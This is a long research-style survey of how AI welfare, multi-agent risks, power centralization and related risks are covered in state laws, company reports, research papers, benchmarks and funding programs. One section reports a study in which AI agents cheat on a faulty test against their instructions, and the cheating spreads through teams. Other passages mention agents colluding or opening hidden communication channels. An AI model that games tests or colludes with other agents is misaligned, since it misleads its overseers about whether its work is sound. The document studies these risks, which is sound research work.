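Their main caveat is that AGORA leaves out general laws, even those that apply to AI. Thin coverage in the archive therefore doesn't show that a risk lacks regulation. This could account for the result on environmental harm, since a limit on exhaust fumes applies to a data center's generators whether or not the law mentions AI. Antitrust law may reach companies whose pricing agents collude, and it restrains some concentrations of economic power. Copyright law may give the illustrator a claim. It is uncertain how well any of these laws would work against AI.

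It is hard to name a general law that does the same for AI welfare. Animal-cruelty statutes protect animals, and laws against damaging property protect the owner. This caveat therefore explains the lack of any AI welfare coverage in the federal documents less well than it explains the other gaps.

### State bills that deny AI personhood

The federal figures leave out the states, where legislators have taken up the legal status of AI. Idaho was first, in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (2026), a law review article, recounts how the Idaho bill's sponsor, Tammy Nichols, warned her colleagues of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026), an opinion piece by Tony Rost, counts at least nine states that have introduced or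 enacted such laws. *Proposed Kentucky law would ensure AI isn't considered a 'person'* (James, 2026) reports on a bill in a tenth state that would also stop people from using AI to shield themselves from criminal liability.

Some of these bills stall. Oklahoma's House passed its bill 94 to 2 in March 2026, but Legilist's *HB 3546* (2026) lists no action after April 21. HPPR's *Oklahoma holding back on AI regulations amid Trump's order* (2026) reports that in June the bill's sponsor was looking for ways to revive some of his AI proposals.

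Whether a state bill counts as coverage of AI welfare depends on which kind of bill it is.

Utah's law on legal personhood falls short because it contains nothing about sentience. According to ETO AGORA's *Utah HB 249 (Utah Legal Personhood Amendments)* (2024), it bars courts, the legislature and other public bodies from recognizing legal personhood in AI, along with land, bodies of water, weather, plants and animals. The Regulatory Review notes that bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list of eleven categories. It also notes that the Washington bill followed a local vote to give the Snohomish River legal rights, which suggests that AI was not the main concern.

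Other bills come closer to addressing AI welfare. The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* would declare AI systems nonsentient, and the Missouri House's *HB 1746*, a separate bill from the one that copies Utah, would do the same for all purposes under state law. AI welfare depends on whether an AI system can feel anything, and these bills would settle that question by law. A lenient coder could score them as brief mentions, but a strict one would object that a document has to address the risk, and these bills deny that the risk exists. Saeri and colleagues counted a statement in a company document only if it recognized a risk as real or relevant, and that rule would exclude these bills. No reasonable coder would give them the top score, because they contain no measures to protect AI systems.

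The sponsors of state bills denying AI personhood mostly had other concerns. SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood amid growing fight* reports that lawmakers and legal experts fear companies could escape responsibility by blaming an AI that counts as a person. Ohio's bill reflects that fear. Under the bill, an AI system could not bear liability, own property, marry or hold a leadership position in a company, according to Strohacker's *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis* (2025).

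Legal personhood and welfare are separate matters. A corporation is a legal person even though it feels nothing. Animals aren't legal persons, as Utah's law specifies, but cruelty laws still protect them. A state could therefore consistently deny AI personhood and later forbid people to mistreat it.

AI welfare would still be among the least covered risks if these bills were counted. AGORA contains the Utah law, so the MIT map presumably included it, and AI welfare still had the least coverage of any risk. Even if all ten states' bills were in the archive and every one counted as a mention, they would make up only about 1% of its documents. That might be enough to move AI welfare above multi-agent risks, but the bills are meant to end consideration of AI welfare.

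A few changes would turn the nine states' laws and bills into real coverage. Rost objects that none of them expires or provides for a scientific review. He suggests a ten-year limit, or a clause that would oblige legislators to reconsider if a body such as the National Academies found that the science had materially changed. He does not ask legislators to recognize AI as a person now, and he accepts that companies shouldn't be able to shift blame onto their software. Britain has a standing committee that advises Parliament on animal sentience as the evidence develops. A law that set up a similar committee for AI would count as coverage of AI welfare under any of these coding rules, even if the committee concluded that no existing system can feel anything.

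## What large companies leave out of their public reports

Listed companies in the United States and Britain must tell investors about the main risks to their business, but hardly any rules specify which AI risks to cover, so companies largely choose what to write about AI. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri and colleagues found that 32 of the world's 100 largest companies did not publicly acknowledge a single AI risk. They estimated that 62% of the largest 1,000 didn't either.

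### How the team looked for acknowledgements

The team selected the 100 largest companies by market value on December 15, 2025, and another 100 at random from those ranked 101 to 1,000. In the estimates for the top 1,000, each randomly selected company counts nine times because it represents nine of the 900 in that range.

The audit covered 539 documents, including an annual report from every company as well as sustainability reports, AI principles and corporate policies. Software extracted the text around any of 165 search terms, and a language model, GPT-5.2, classified each passage by which risk, if any, it acknowledged. On a test sample of 500 passages, the model agreed with human coders somewhat better than the coders agreed with one another. A human reviewer then checked the model's evidence for each company and risk and made the final decision. This review is better at removing false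 positives than at finding passages the model missed.

In June 2026 the team also invited companies to send corrections. It reached 173 by email and 16 replied, so for most companies the collection relies on the team's own searches.

The search terms specific to power centralization were "AI monopoly", "AI market concentration" and "AI power concentration", phrases that few annual reports would use. But the software also searched for "AI" itself, so it would have caught a passage about AI and power however the company worded it.

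| Risk | Largest 100 companies | Estimate for largest 1,000 (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| AI welfare | 0% | 0% (0–2.7%) |
| Power centralization | 0% | 0% (0–2.7%) |
| Information-ecosystem pollution | 0% | 0% (0–2.7%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 0% | 0.9% (0–4.9%) |
| Multi-agent risks | 1% | 0.1% (0.1–2.8%) |
| AI pursuing its own goals (misalignment) | 2% | 0.2% (0.2–2.9%) |
| Loss of human agency | 4% | 0.4% (0.4–3.1%) |
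| Devaluation of human effort | 25% | 10.6% (5.8–15.4%) |
| Discrimination | 41% | 18.5% (12.4–24.6%) |

The top 100 companies made 292 acknowledgements of AI risks, counting each risk once per company. Devaluation of human effort accounts for 25 of these, and the other six risks at issue account for five in total. We again use loss of human agency as a proxy for gradual disempowerment.

### Near misses behind the zeros

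The zeros for the top 100 have no sampling error, since the team looked at all 100 companies. But some of them depend on the MIT list's category boundaries.

Information-ecosystem pollution is the clearest case of a risk that would probably not have scored zero if its entry had been slightly wider. The entry describes highly personalized misinformation that traps people in filter bubbles. IBM warns in one document that a surge of deepfakes "could erode the public's trust in what they see and hear", which is close to the general idea of losing a shared reality. The team presents that passage as an example of disinformation, a separate risk that 12% of the top 100 companies acknowledged.

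Palantir, a data-analysis company, came close to acknowledging competitive dynamics when it wrote, in a response to an Australian discussion paper, that self-regulation would not be enough to stop companies from deploying technology carelessly for profit. The team classified this as a governance failure risk instead. Of the 200 companies, the team credited only Wolters Kluwer, a publisher and software firm outside the top 100, with acknowledging competitive dynamics. It warned that some other vendors "may be tempted to cut corners" to stay competitive.

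Only IBM acknowledges multi-agent risks, and it does so narrowly. It notes that agents working in the background alongside other agents could open hidden communication channels unless their inputs and outputs are properly checked. Mastercard comes close in a passage about diverging national AI standards, which it expects to cause trust problems between agents from different blocs. That passage was also classified as governance failure.

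The 4% figure for loss of human agency is weaker evidence of interest in gradual disempowerment than it seems. IBM is concerned that AI agents could affect people's ability to think critically and act independently, but Salesforce's concern is that an AI might send emails a sales manager hasn't approved.

The published examples contain no comparable near miss for power centralization or AI welfare. Those two zeros are the most solid.

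### A quarter of companies on the devaluation of human effort

Devaluation of human effort is among the least mentioned risks in federal documents, but it is the fifth most acknowledged by large companies. The example passages show that companies acknowledge it because of concerns about intellectual property. Disney is unsure whether copyright will protect works made with generative AI. L'Oréal asks who owns such works and whether they infringe others' rights. Apple mentions the use of copyrighted material to train models, and Qualcomm says it could lose intellectual property rights by using AI in product development.

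All four published examples from the top 100 concern the company's own legal position. The fifth, from Itōchū, a Japanese trading house outside the top 100, describes how AI imitations of performers' voices deprive the performers of income and damage their work. Only this example is about the harm that the MIT entry mainly describes, which would also include an illustrator losing commissions to an image generator.

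The MIT list has no separate entry for intellectual property disputes, so they are counted under this one. The team's search terms for the entry include "AI and copyright" and "training data rights". The 25% therefore seems to measure mostly how many companies see a legal risk in AI-generated work, although five examples are too few to establish the proportion. Job losses have their own entry, under inequality and unemployment, and only three of the top 100 companies acknowledged that risk, which also supports this reading.

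### Companies that build general-purpose models

Thirteen of the top 100 companies develop general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks. They acknowledged 8.1 risks on average, compared with 2.9 across the top 100. Eleven of the thirteen acknowledged discrimination, and nine acknowledged the devaluation of human effort. Four acknowledged dangerous capabilities, such as skill at deception or at developing weapons. Two acknowledged misalignment, two acknowledged the loss of human agency, and one acknowledged multi-agent risks. Four other risks were not acknowledged by any of the top 100.

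With only thirteen companies, each one accounts for almost eight percentage points. The companies also play different roles in AI. Building general-purpose models is the main AI role of Alphabet, Meta and Alibaba, but not of the other ten, which include Samsung, IBM and China Mobile.

The team sampled only publicly listed companies, so OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek are missing. It also left out model cards, the documents that developers publish about individual models, reasoning that they describe a system rather than how a company governs AI. A developer that discussed misalignment only in its model cards would be counted as not mentioning it. The 15% therefore applies only to the corporate documents of large listed technology companies, and is a poor guide to what the leading AI developers have written about misalignment.

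### Do companies report only what threatens them?

Saeri and colleagues attribute the pattern to self-interest. Drawing on earlier research into corporate reporting, they argue that companies free to choose what they report will include the risks that affect their own finances and leave out those that harm markets, institutions and the public instead. Companies don't concentrate on the risks that experts rate most severe.

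The 25% score for the devaluation of human work supports the explanation that companies report risks to themselves rather than to society, because they mostly mean intellectual property. The high score for weapons and cyberattacks (35%) also supports it, because companies such as PepsiCo and T-Mobile are writing about criminals who use AI against the companies' systems.

The risks that no report mentioned mostly fit this pattern too. A retailer would not have to pay if citizens could no longer agree on basic facts, or if a chatbot turned out to suffer. A dominant company might even have a reason not to mention power centralization, since warning that AI concentrates power could attract the attention of competition authorities.

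Discrimination and environmental harm fall largely on other people, yet 41% of the top 100 companies acknowledged discrimination and 16% acknowledged environmental harm. Both can also cost companies money, since a biased hiring tool leads to lawsuits and data centers run up electricity bills. But almost any risk that companies acknowledge will turn out to cost them something, so financial self-interest can be made to explain almost any disclosure.

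A better test is a risk that could cost companies money but that they still don't mention, such as multi-agent risk. An insurer whose claims software negotiates with garages' AI agents could overpay for thousands of repairs, so self-interest should lead it to warn shareholders. Only one company in 100 mentioned a risk of this kind. The risk's novelty probably explains this better than self-interest does. Just 8% of the documents date from 2026, and many companies may not have had agents dealing with other companies' agents when they wrote them.

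### What British annual reports can register

A larger study of British companies used different categories from the MIT list, which helps to separate what companies worry about from how the list classifies their concerns. Jaworski and Sutton (2026), in *The AI Risk Observatory*, used a language model to classify passages about AI in 9,821 annual reports from 1,362 UK listed companies, published between 2020 and early 2026. The share of reports that mention AI as a risk rose from 2.8% in 2020 to 41.2% in 2025. For the FTSE 100, Britain's largest listed companies, the share reached 68.6%. That is almost the same as among the world's 100 largest companies, 68% of which acknowledged at least one risk.

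*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that the share of companies mentioning AI in their annual filings to the US securities regulator grew from 13% in 2020 to 51% in 2024. These figures count any mention of AI, not just mentions of its risks.

Few of the British reports discuss AI risk in detail. Jaworski and Sutton call a disclosure substantive if it describes a specific mechanism and gives concrete controls, named systems or measurable targets. They give the example of a company that has set aside £5 million to bring three high-risk systems into line with the EU's AI Act by a certain date. A statement that AI regulation may affect the company's obligations doesn't qualify. In 2025, 643 reports (41.2%) mentioned AI risk. Of these, 67 were substantive, which is 10.4% of the reports that mentioned AI risk and 4.3% of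 all reports.

The 4.3% figure is a little strict, because each report gets the rating that most of its risk passages have. A report with one detailed passage and three vague ones doesn't count as substantive, so the share of reports with at least one detailed passage is at least 4.3% and probably higher.

The study sorts risks into ten categories, and a report can fall under several. The table shows which categories the seven risks would most likely fall under.

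| Risk | Nearest category | Share of 2025 reports | What the category records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | Strategic and competitive | 27.4% | Losing business or profit margins to rivals because of AI |
| Multi-agent risks | Operational and technical | 24.2% | Unreliable or unsafe AI of any kind |
| Devaluation of human effort | Regulatory and compliance | 20.5% | Legal exposure, including over intellectual property |
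| Devaluation of human effort | Workforce impacts | 8.5% | Displaced workers and skills gaps |
| AI welfare | Reputational and ethical, at most | 15.9% | Lost trust, bias, ethical concerns |
| Power centralization | Third-party and supply chain | 12.2% | Dependence on AI vendors |
| Information-ecosystem pollution | Information integrity | 10.4% | Misinformation and deepfakes |
| Gradual disempowerment | None | – | – |

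Only the information integrity category closely matches the risk listed beside it, and even that category includes deliberate disinformation. A report about colluding agents would be counted among ordinary software failures. A report about the suffering of AI systems would be counted, if at all, as an ethical or reputational concern. We therefore can't tell from the study how often British companies mention either risk.

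Jaworski and Sutton checked whether their categories missed anything by letting the model label 100 risk passages in its own words. The 96 it managed to classify revealed no theme outside the ten. But if one passage in 100 concerned a rarer risk, a sample of that size would contain no example of it more than a third of the time. The shares are also rough. When the model and a human sorted the same passages into the ten categories, their labels overlapped by only about a third on average.

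Still, the first row of the table is the best evidence for the self-interest explanation. British companies mention competition more than any other AI risk, while none of the world's 100 largest companies acknowledged competitive dynamics, which is a different danger. Companies readily write about the danger of losing the AI race, much as Congress does, but almost never about what the race might do to everyone else.

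Companies similarly describe power centralization as a purchasing problem. About one in eight British reports mentions risks from AI suppliers, such as depending on a vendor or a chain of vendors. Microsoft appears as an AI provider in 98 reports, about twice as many as Google. A company that can't easily leave its AI provider is experiencing a small part of that centralization.

### Silence and inaction

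These results could instead mean that companies do more about AI risks than they publish, and there is a hint of this in the data from Saeri and colleagues. Of the top 100 companies, 71 publicly described at least one measure against AI risks, but only 68 acknowledged any specific risk. At least three companies therefore described safeguards without naming a risk they were meant to address.

Jaworski and Sutton list several reasons why a company might stay vague. Annual reports may tend to use cautious, general language about anything new. Boards may lack the expertise or the internal data to be specific. Some companies may mention AI risk mainly to show regulators and investors that they are aware of it. Specific statements could also create legal liability or frighten shareholders. Of these reasons, only the lack of expertise or data means that the company isn't managing its risks well.

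Annual reports also leave out harm that AI has already caused. In the entire British collection, the model flagged only seven reports as describing actual harm from AI. Jaworski and Sutton checked them by hand and found that four described real incidents. British listed companies have almost certainly had more than four such incidents in six years.

Disclosure also varies by market. In 2025, 57.8% of reports from companies on the London Stock Exchange's Main Market mentioned AI risk, compared with 6.4% on AIM, the exchange's market for smaller companies. AIM's lighter governance rules may explain only part of the gap, because its companies also have fewer people to write such reports.

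Some of the neglected risks may also not be any single company's responsibility to report. The Australian AI Safety Institute's *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study by the research organization Gradient Institute, points out that when interacting agents belong to different organizations, no organization's controls reach all of them. Power centralization and competitive dynamics also arise from what many companies do together.

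Lack of control is a good reason not to expect a company to solve such a risk alone, but a weaker reason for the company not to mention it. Companies don't control the criminals who attack them either, yet a third of the top 100 mention AI-enabled attacks or weapons. In a separate survey by Saeri and colleagues, experts held companies that deploy AI more responsible for multi-agent risks than for any other risk. Of the 96 companies in the top 100 that deploy AI, one acknowledged multi-agent risks.

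Which companies are silent matters more for AI welfare. Most of the top 100 only use or adapt AI, and few readers would expect a soft-drink maker to discuss whether its sales software can suffer. The thirteen developers have more reason to discuss this because they decide how to train and test the models.

### Asking about agents directly

If companies report mainly what they are asked about, the choice of questions matters. Saeri and colleagues cite a precedent in climate policy. After Britain required listed companies to disclose their greenhouse gas emissions in annual reports, those companies cut emissions by about 8% relative to European peers. For AI, they propose that every large company report on a short list of risks, plus others specific to its industry and role. Companies that deploy AI would have to cover multi-agent risks.

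The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a voluntary framework through which organizations report how they apply the Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The code came out of a process that the G7 countries began in 2023 under Japan's presidency. Tabassi, Tanner, Wirtschafter and colleagues (2026) reviewed the first round of reporting for the Brookings Institution and found that the framework's flexibility let many kinds of organizations take part but made their answers hard to compare.

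The OECD released a second version of its reporting form in May 2026, with more boxes to tick and new questions about AI agents. According to the OECD's *Inside AI risk management*, 31 organizations submitted reports between June and September. One of the form's seven themes, ways to authenticate content and trace its origin, relates to information-ecosystem pollution, but none is devoted to power centralization, competitive dynamics or AI welfare. Saeri and colleagues object that the new version still has no question about which risks organizations are exposed to, so an organization could describe its whole process for managing risks without naming any of them.

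OECD's *HIROSHIMA AI PROCESS VOLUNTARY REPORTING FRAMEWORK V2.0* includes, in its list of ways to identify risks, a separate checkbox for assessing "risks arising from interactions among multiple AI agents", with a follow-up question for anyone who ticks it. This separates multi-agent risks from those of a single agent that plans and acts by itself, a distinction that neither the British categories nor most annual reports make.

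OECD's *Governing agentic AI*, published on December 1, 2026, reports early results. Of the 31 organizations, 26 build or deploy agents, and 20 of those have specific practices for identifying risks from agents. That is a far higher rate than the top 100's documents would suggest, but organizations that volunteer for such a framework are likely to be more careful than most. A practice for examining one agent may also miss problems that arise when agents interact. Eight of the 26 assess the model and the whole system around it, including the tools and data an agent can reach and the other systems it connects to. Those eight are the most likely to notice a problem between agents, since the connected systems may include agents that belong to someone else.

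## What research papers, safety tests and funded programs leave out

A company can work on a risk without mentioning it in an annual report, and universities and charities rarely publish anything comparable. Work by all three appears in research papers, tests of AI models, grants and job titles. Counting these shows how much effort goes into each topic, but not how good the work is or whether there is enough of it, since one paper can solve a problem that fifty others did not.

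### Eighty company papers, none on multi-agent safety

Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to build AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale accidents or misuse. They drew up 11 research approaches from published research agendas and conversations with experts, then assigned each paper to the one that fit best.

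| Approach | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | 39% |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 | 24% |
| Robustness in unusual situations | 10 | 13% |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | 9 | 11% |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | 4% |
| Honest AI | 3 | 4% |
| Safety by design | 2 | 3% |
| Making models forget dangerous knowledge | 2 | 3% |
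| Deliberately misaligned models for study | 1 | 1% |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | 0% |
| Controlling AI that its developer doesn't trust | 0 | 0% |

The second zero is there because control was so new that Delaney and colleagues knew of only one paper anywhere that explicitly took that approach. Newness doesn't explain the neglect of multi-agent safety, because researchers had published an agenda for it in 2020.

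But the selection rules explain part of why the multi-agent count was zero. A paper counted only if a company's website linked to it, or if its first author worked at the company and its title contained certain safety terms. Google DeepMind had a game theory and multi-agent team and had built Melting Pot, a set of tests of how agents cooperate, but the Melting Pot papers didn't meet these rules. Delaney and colleagues say that their count understates what companies do. They also assigned each paper to only one approach. They put debate, in which two models argue before a human judge, under human feedback, although the method could fail if the debaters colluded, which is a multi-agent problem.

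Of the seven risks discussed here, only multi-agent risk has its own approach in this audit. The other six could not have shown up as gaps because the research agendas dealt with technical ways to prevent accidents and misuse.

### Would companies fill the gap themselves?

Companies keep some research private, so Delaney and colleagues also asked what companies stand to gain from each approach. They considered reputation, regulation and how useful the research would make a company's products.

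Companies have little reputational incentive to study multi-agent safety. When one firm's chatbot fails, the public can easily tell whom to blame, but neither firm may be blamed if their agents cause harm together. Regulators also have trouble assigning responsibility in these cases, which makes effective rules hard to write. Firms might also have to test their systems jointly, which could raise antitrust concerns. They do have some commercial incentive, though, because customers will want agents that deal well with other agents.

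Delaney and colleagues concluded that multi-agent safety might progress slowly without help from governments, philanthropists or academics, though they expected it to matter more to companies as those companies built more autonomous systems.

At least one company has since published on the subject. *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems* (Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship program, put five models from five developers into seven situations with other AI systems. It measured whether each model acted as if it cared about the others' welfare, for example by supporting a subordinate agent that expressed distress. Claude Opus 4.8 did so the most. Both it and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed more regard for models of their own families than for other models.

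Regard for one another's welfare could help agents cooperate on useful work, but it could also make misaligned agents more likely to help each other. Cassel and colleagues cite a recent incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, as evidence of this danger, though they say it is unclear whether regard for welfare played any part.

The study appeared on Anthropic's website and its first author lists Anthropic as an affiliation, so the share would probably be above zero if the 2024 count were repeated, but one study isn't enough to estimate how far above. The study is also relevant to AI welfare, since how models treat each other would matter if they had interests of their own.

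### Few papers on AI in everyday use

Delaney and colleagues looked only at research on making AI safe during development. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, 2025) examined how much researchers study AI after its release. They gathered 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (the same three plus Meta and Microsoft) and six American universities. With help from a language model, they classified 1,178 of them as research on safety and reliability.

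Strauss and colleagues then searched titles and abstracts for words associated with eight high-risk areas: medicine, finance, commercial uses such as advertising and hiring, misinformation, influence on behavior, accuracy, copyright, and disclosure. Papers in these areas made up about 4% of the corporate total (67 of 1,527) and 6% of the academic total (217 of 3,578). These totals are smaller than the raw paper counts because the researchers divided each paper among its authors' institutions. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

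The 4% is a share of all generative AI papers, most of which have nothing to do with safety, not a share of safety research. Many of the matching papers aren't safety research either, including about four in five of those on finance. The search can also miss relevant work. It identified medical papers by terms for hospitals, clinicians and health insurance, so it would miss a paper on a chatbot that misleads patients if the abstract used none of those terms.

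Two of the seven risks can register in these eight areas, both loosely:

- The misinformation search would find some work on information-ecosystem pollution, but its terms (spam, phishing, disinformation and misinformation) mostly describe deception. A paper about people drifting into separate realities without being lied to could escape it.
- The copyright search touches on the devaluation of human effort. It found only about five papers, and its terms concern data licensing and attribution, not whether illustrators can still earn a living.

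The catalog and policy audits list AI welfare as a gap, but in their audit Strauss and colleagues treat it as closer to a distraction. They cite corporate research on models' consciousness as a sign that companies give too much attention to speculative dangers and too little to the products they already sell. They attribute this partly to commercial incentives and partly to a philosophy centered on existential risk.

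Results also depend on which research community the auditors sample. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared 1,780 papers on AI safety with 1,775 from the two main conferences on AI ethics. Collusion between agents came up almost exclusively in the safety papers, while working conditions and the environment came up much more in the ethics papers. About 95% of all the papers barely engaged with the other field. Auditors who count only safety papers could therefore report a gap that ethics researchers have spent years filling, and those who count only ethics papers could make the same mistake about multi-agent risks.

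### Test questions and the EU's list

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must assess whether their models pose systemic risks. The accompanying code of practice lists 13 capabilities and nine tendencies to consider. Two of the tendencies are multi-agent risks: colluding with other AI systems, and failing to coordinate or coming into conflict with them.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) checked whether six well-known benchmarks, or standard sets of test questions, cover the list. Experts labeled 597 questions by hand, and the language model that best matched their labels, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified all 194,955. The table shows some of the results. A question can count under more than one item.

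| Item on the EU list | Questions | Share of all questions |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to make things up | 104,640 | 53.7% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% |
| Unreliable performance | 36,258 | 18.6% |
| Misalignment with human intent | 813 | 0.4% |
| Ability to manipulate or deceive | 642 | 0.3% |
| Ability to carry out cyberattacks | 31 | 0.02% |
| Knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear threats | 17 | 0.01% |
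| Ability to evade human oversight | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to copy or improve itself | 0 | 0% |
| Ability to do AI research | 0 | 0% |
| Collusion with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |
| Poor coordination or conflict with other AI systems | 0 | 0% |

Prandi and colleagues matched the items to systemic risks themselves, because the code doesn't. By their classification, 88.2% of the questions relate to harmful manipulation, 1.7% to chemical, biological and nuclear risks, 0.8% to cyberattacks and 0.4% to loss of control.

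These shares overstate how well the benchmarks cover these risks. The 88.2% is the sum of five items, which counts some questions more than once, and only 642 questions test manipulation itself. Nearly all of the loss-of-control questions come from the misalignment item, and most of those are philosophy-exam questions about ethical theories.

However, the zeros don't show that developers never test for the missing items. MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, supplies 59% of the material and wasn't designed to test whether a model can escape oversight. Prandi and colleagues counted most of its questions as tests of making things up, reasoning that a wrong answer to a factual question is an invented fact. The six benchmarks they analyzed don't include SecureBio, a biosecurity test they found that OpenAI and Anthropic report using, or the confidential tests that outside organizations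 run for developers. Their results do support their main conclusion, that a developer can't demonstrate compliance using these benchmarks alone.

Adding more questions of the same kind wouldn't help the benchmarks cover the two multi-agent items, because all six benchmarks question one model at a time and collusion requires at least two. Prandi and colleagues call for interactive test environments instead.

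This audit could not cover AI welfare. According to Digital Minds Newsletter's *Digital Minds in 2025*, the code lists risks to non-human welfare among those developers should consider, but none of the 22 capabilities and tendencies corresponds to these risks.

### How cheating spreads among agents

In the interactive experiments of *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the automatic tests was faulty and rejected correct code. Agents could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass the faulty test, which their instructions forbade.

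When Vaid tested agents alone, only 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting cheats didn't fully stop agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that saw the cheats, nearly all of which were marked as rejected, 59 went on to cheat. Vaid suggests that agents may take an accepted cheat as permission, and that even a rejected one shows them a method. Evidence for the permission explanation comes from agents that worked alone with an empty record. When their instructions said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 without such a sentence.

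Warnings from honest agents worked better. In another experiment, one cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test reduced that number to 12, and two warnings reduced it to 2. But a warning helped much less once the record showed the cheat as accepted.

The 94% appears to come from a single OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna, and results for other models vary widely. After one cheat was accepted, gpt-4.1's cheating rate rose from 9% to 86%, and gpt-5.6-terra's rose from 17% to 58%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. That ranking may not hold elsewhere, since Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats far more often than a GPT model did.

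Each task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest, but when the same networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

Even so, this is a clear case of a multi-agent risk, because a model that nearly always follows the rules on its own can break them among other agents. Testing one agent at a time would have missed it. Vaid works at Harvard Business School, which fits Delaney and colleagues' expectation that academics would have to do some of this work.

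### Staff and money for AI welfare

AI welfare gets the least coverage in catalogs and federal documents and none in large companies' reports, though it has dedicated staff, grants and fellowships.

Kyle Fish joined Anthropic in September 2024 to investigate whether models might deserve moral consideration, as Transformer's *Anthropic has hired an 'AI welfare' researcher* reported. The next year, the company advertised for a researcher to join a program that its job posting, *Research Engineer / Scientist, Model Welfare*, called "newly formed." QOSHE's *Anthropic Is Hiring Researchers to Study A.I. Consciousness and Welfare* described the opening as one more full-time position, so the team was tiny.

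The program has nonetheless led to concrete measures. According to the Digital Minds Newsletter, in 2025 Anthropic gave models a way to leave distressing conversations, began discussing welfare in the documents it publishes about new models, and arranged for the nonprofit Eleos AI Research to assess a model's welfare. The company audit by Saeri and colleagues did not cover any of these measures.

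Philanthropists entered the field at about the same time. In 2025, Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, coordinated the first large call for proposals on AI consciousness and welfare. Longview's *Research Fellowships on Digital Sentience* names two other funders, Macroscopic Ventures and The Navigation Fund. According to a notice reproduced by Granted AI, the money ran out with about $2.5 million in vetted projects still unfunded.

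A second call, Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals*, closed in July 2026. It offered typical grants of $50,000 to $2 million and research fellowships of $55,000 to $150,000 a year, but gave no total. It also mentioned that Google DeepMind, like Anthropic, had hired people to work on these questions in the past year.

Longview considers people scarcer than money in the field of digital sentience. One of its grantmakers wrote in *Digital Sentience Funding Opportunities* in 2025 that only "a few dozen people" worked on the subject full-time, and Longview's 2026 call still lists the shortage of people as the main bottleneck. Longview has a reason to stress the field's neglect because it raises money for this cause, but few others are as well placed to know who works on it.

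For comparison, Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reports a single $160 million grant from the funder Coefficient Giving to a nonprofit that works on aligning AI with human interests. That grant is 80 times the top of Longview's typical range.

Estimates of funding for AI welfare depend heavily on which projects are included. The Astera Institute plans to spend more than $600 million over ten years on neuroscience, including research on how the brain produces conscious experience. The results could help settle whether an AI system can feel anything. Including the project would make AI welfare look very well funded, even though the research is about brains.

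Some people would also disagree that more money for AI welfare is an improvement. Suleyman (2026), in *A warning about 'model welfare'*, argues that AI systems are not conscious and that training them to think they might be will make them harder to control. Suleyman runs Microsoft AI, a competitor of Anthropic, and he mainly criticizes the document Anthropic uses to shape the values of its Claude models. In it, Anthropic says it is unsure whether Claude is a "moral patient", meaning a being whose interests matter morally. If Suleyman is right, the field needs fewer people. Longview Philanthropy recognizes part of this worry in its call, which warns against excessive sympathy for AI as well as against denying future evidence.

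### Work on other risks under other names

Programs for multi-agent risks and gradual disempowerment are harder to count because some of the work goes by other names. Multi-agent safety has a dedicated funder, the Cooperative AI Foundation. In 2024 its board included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Allan Dafoe of Google DeepMind. Delaney and colleagues took this as a sign that company leaders cared more about the topic than their publications suggested. But Longview's call for AI welfare also invites research on interactions between agents and trials of institutions to govern them. A grant for such a trial could count toward either multi-agent risks or gradual disempowerment.

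The same call lists gradual disempowerment among its governance topics. Anthropic has also hired people whose work comes close to it. Anthropic says that, among the founding hires of its Anthropic Institute, Matt Botvinick will lead work on AI and the rule of law, and the economist Anton Korinek will study how AI could reshape economic activity. States and economies are two of the three areas in which Kulveit and colleagues expect people to lose influence. But neither description mentions gradual disempowerment, and a project on the economy could end up being about wages. An audit could therefore count both hires or neither as coverage of gradual disempowerment, depending on how strict its criteria are.

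Grants are a poor measure of work on competitive dynamics because the most direct remedy is for a developer to slow down. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from vast amounts of data. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. As an experiment, Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

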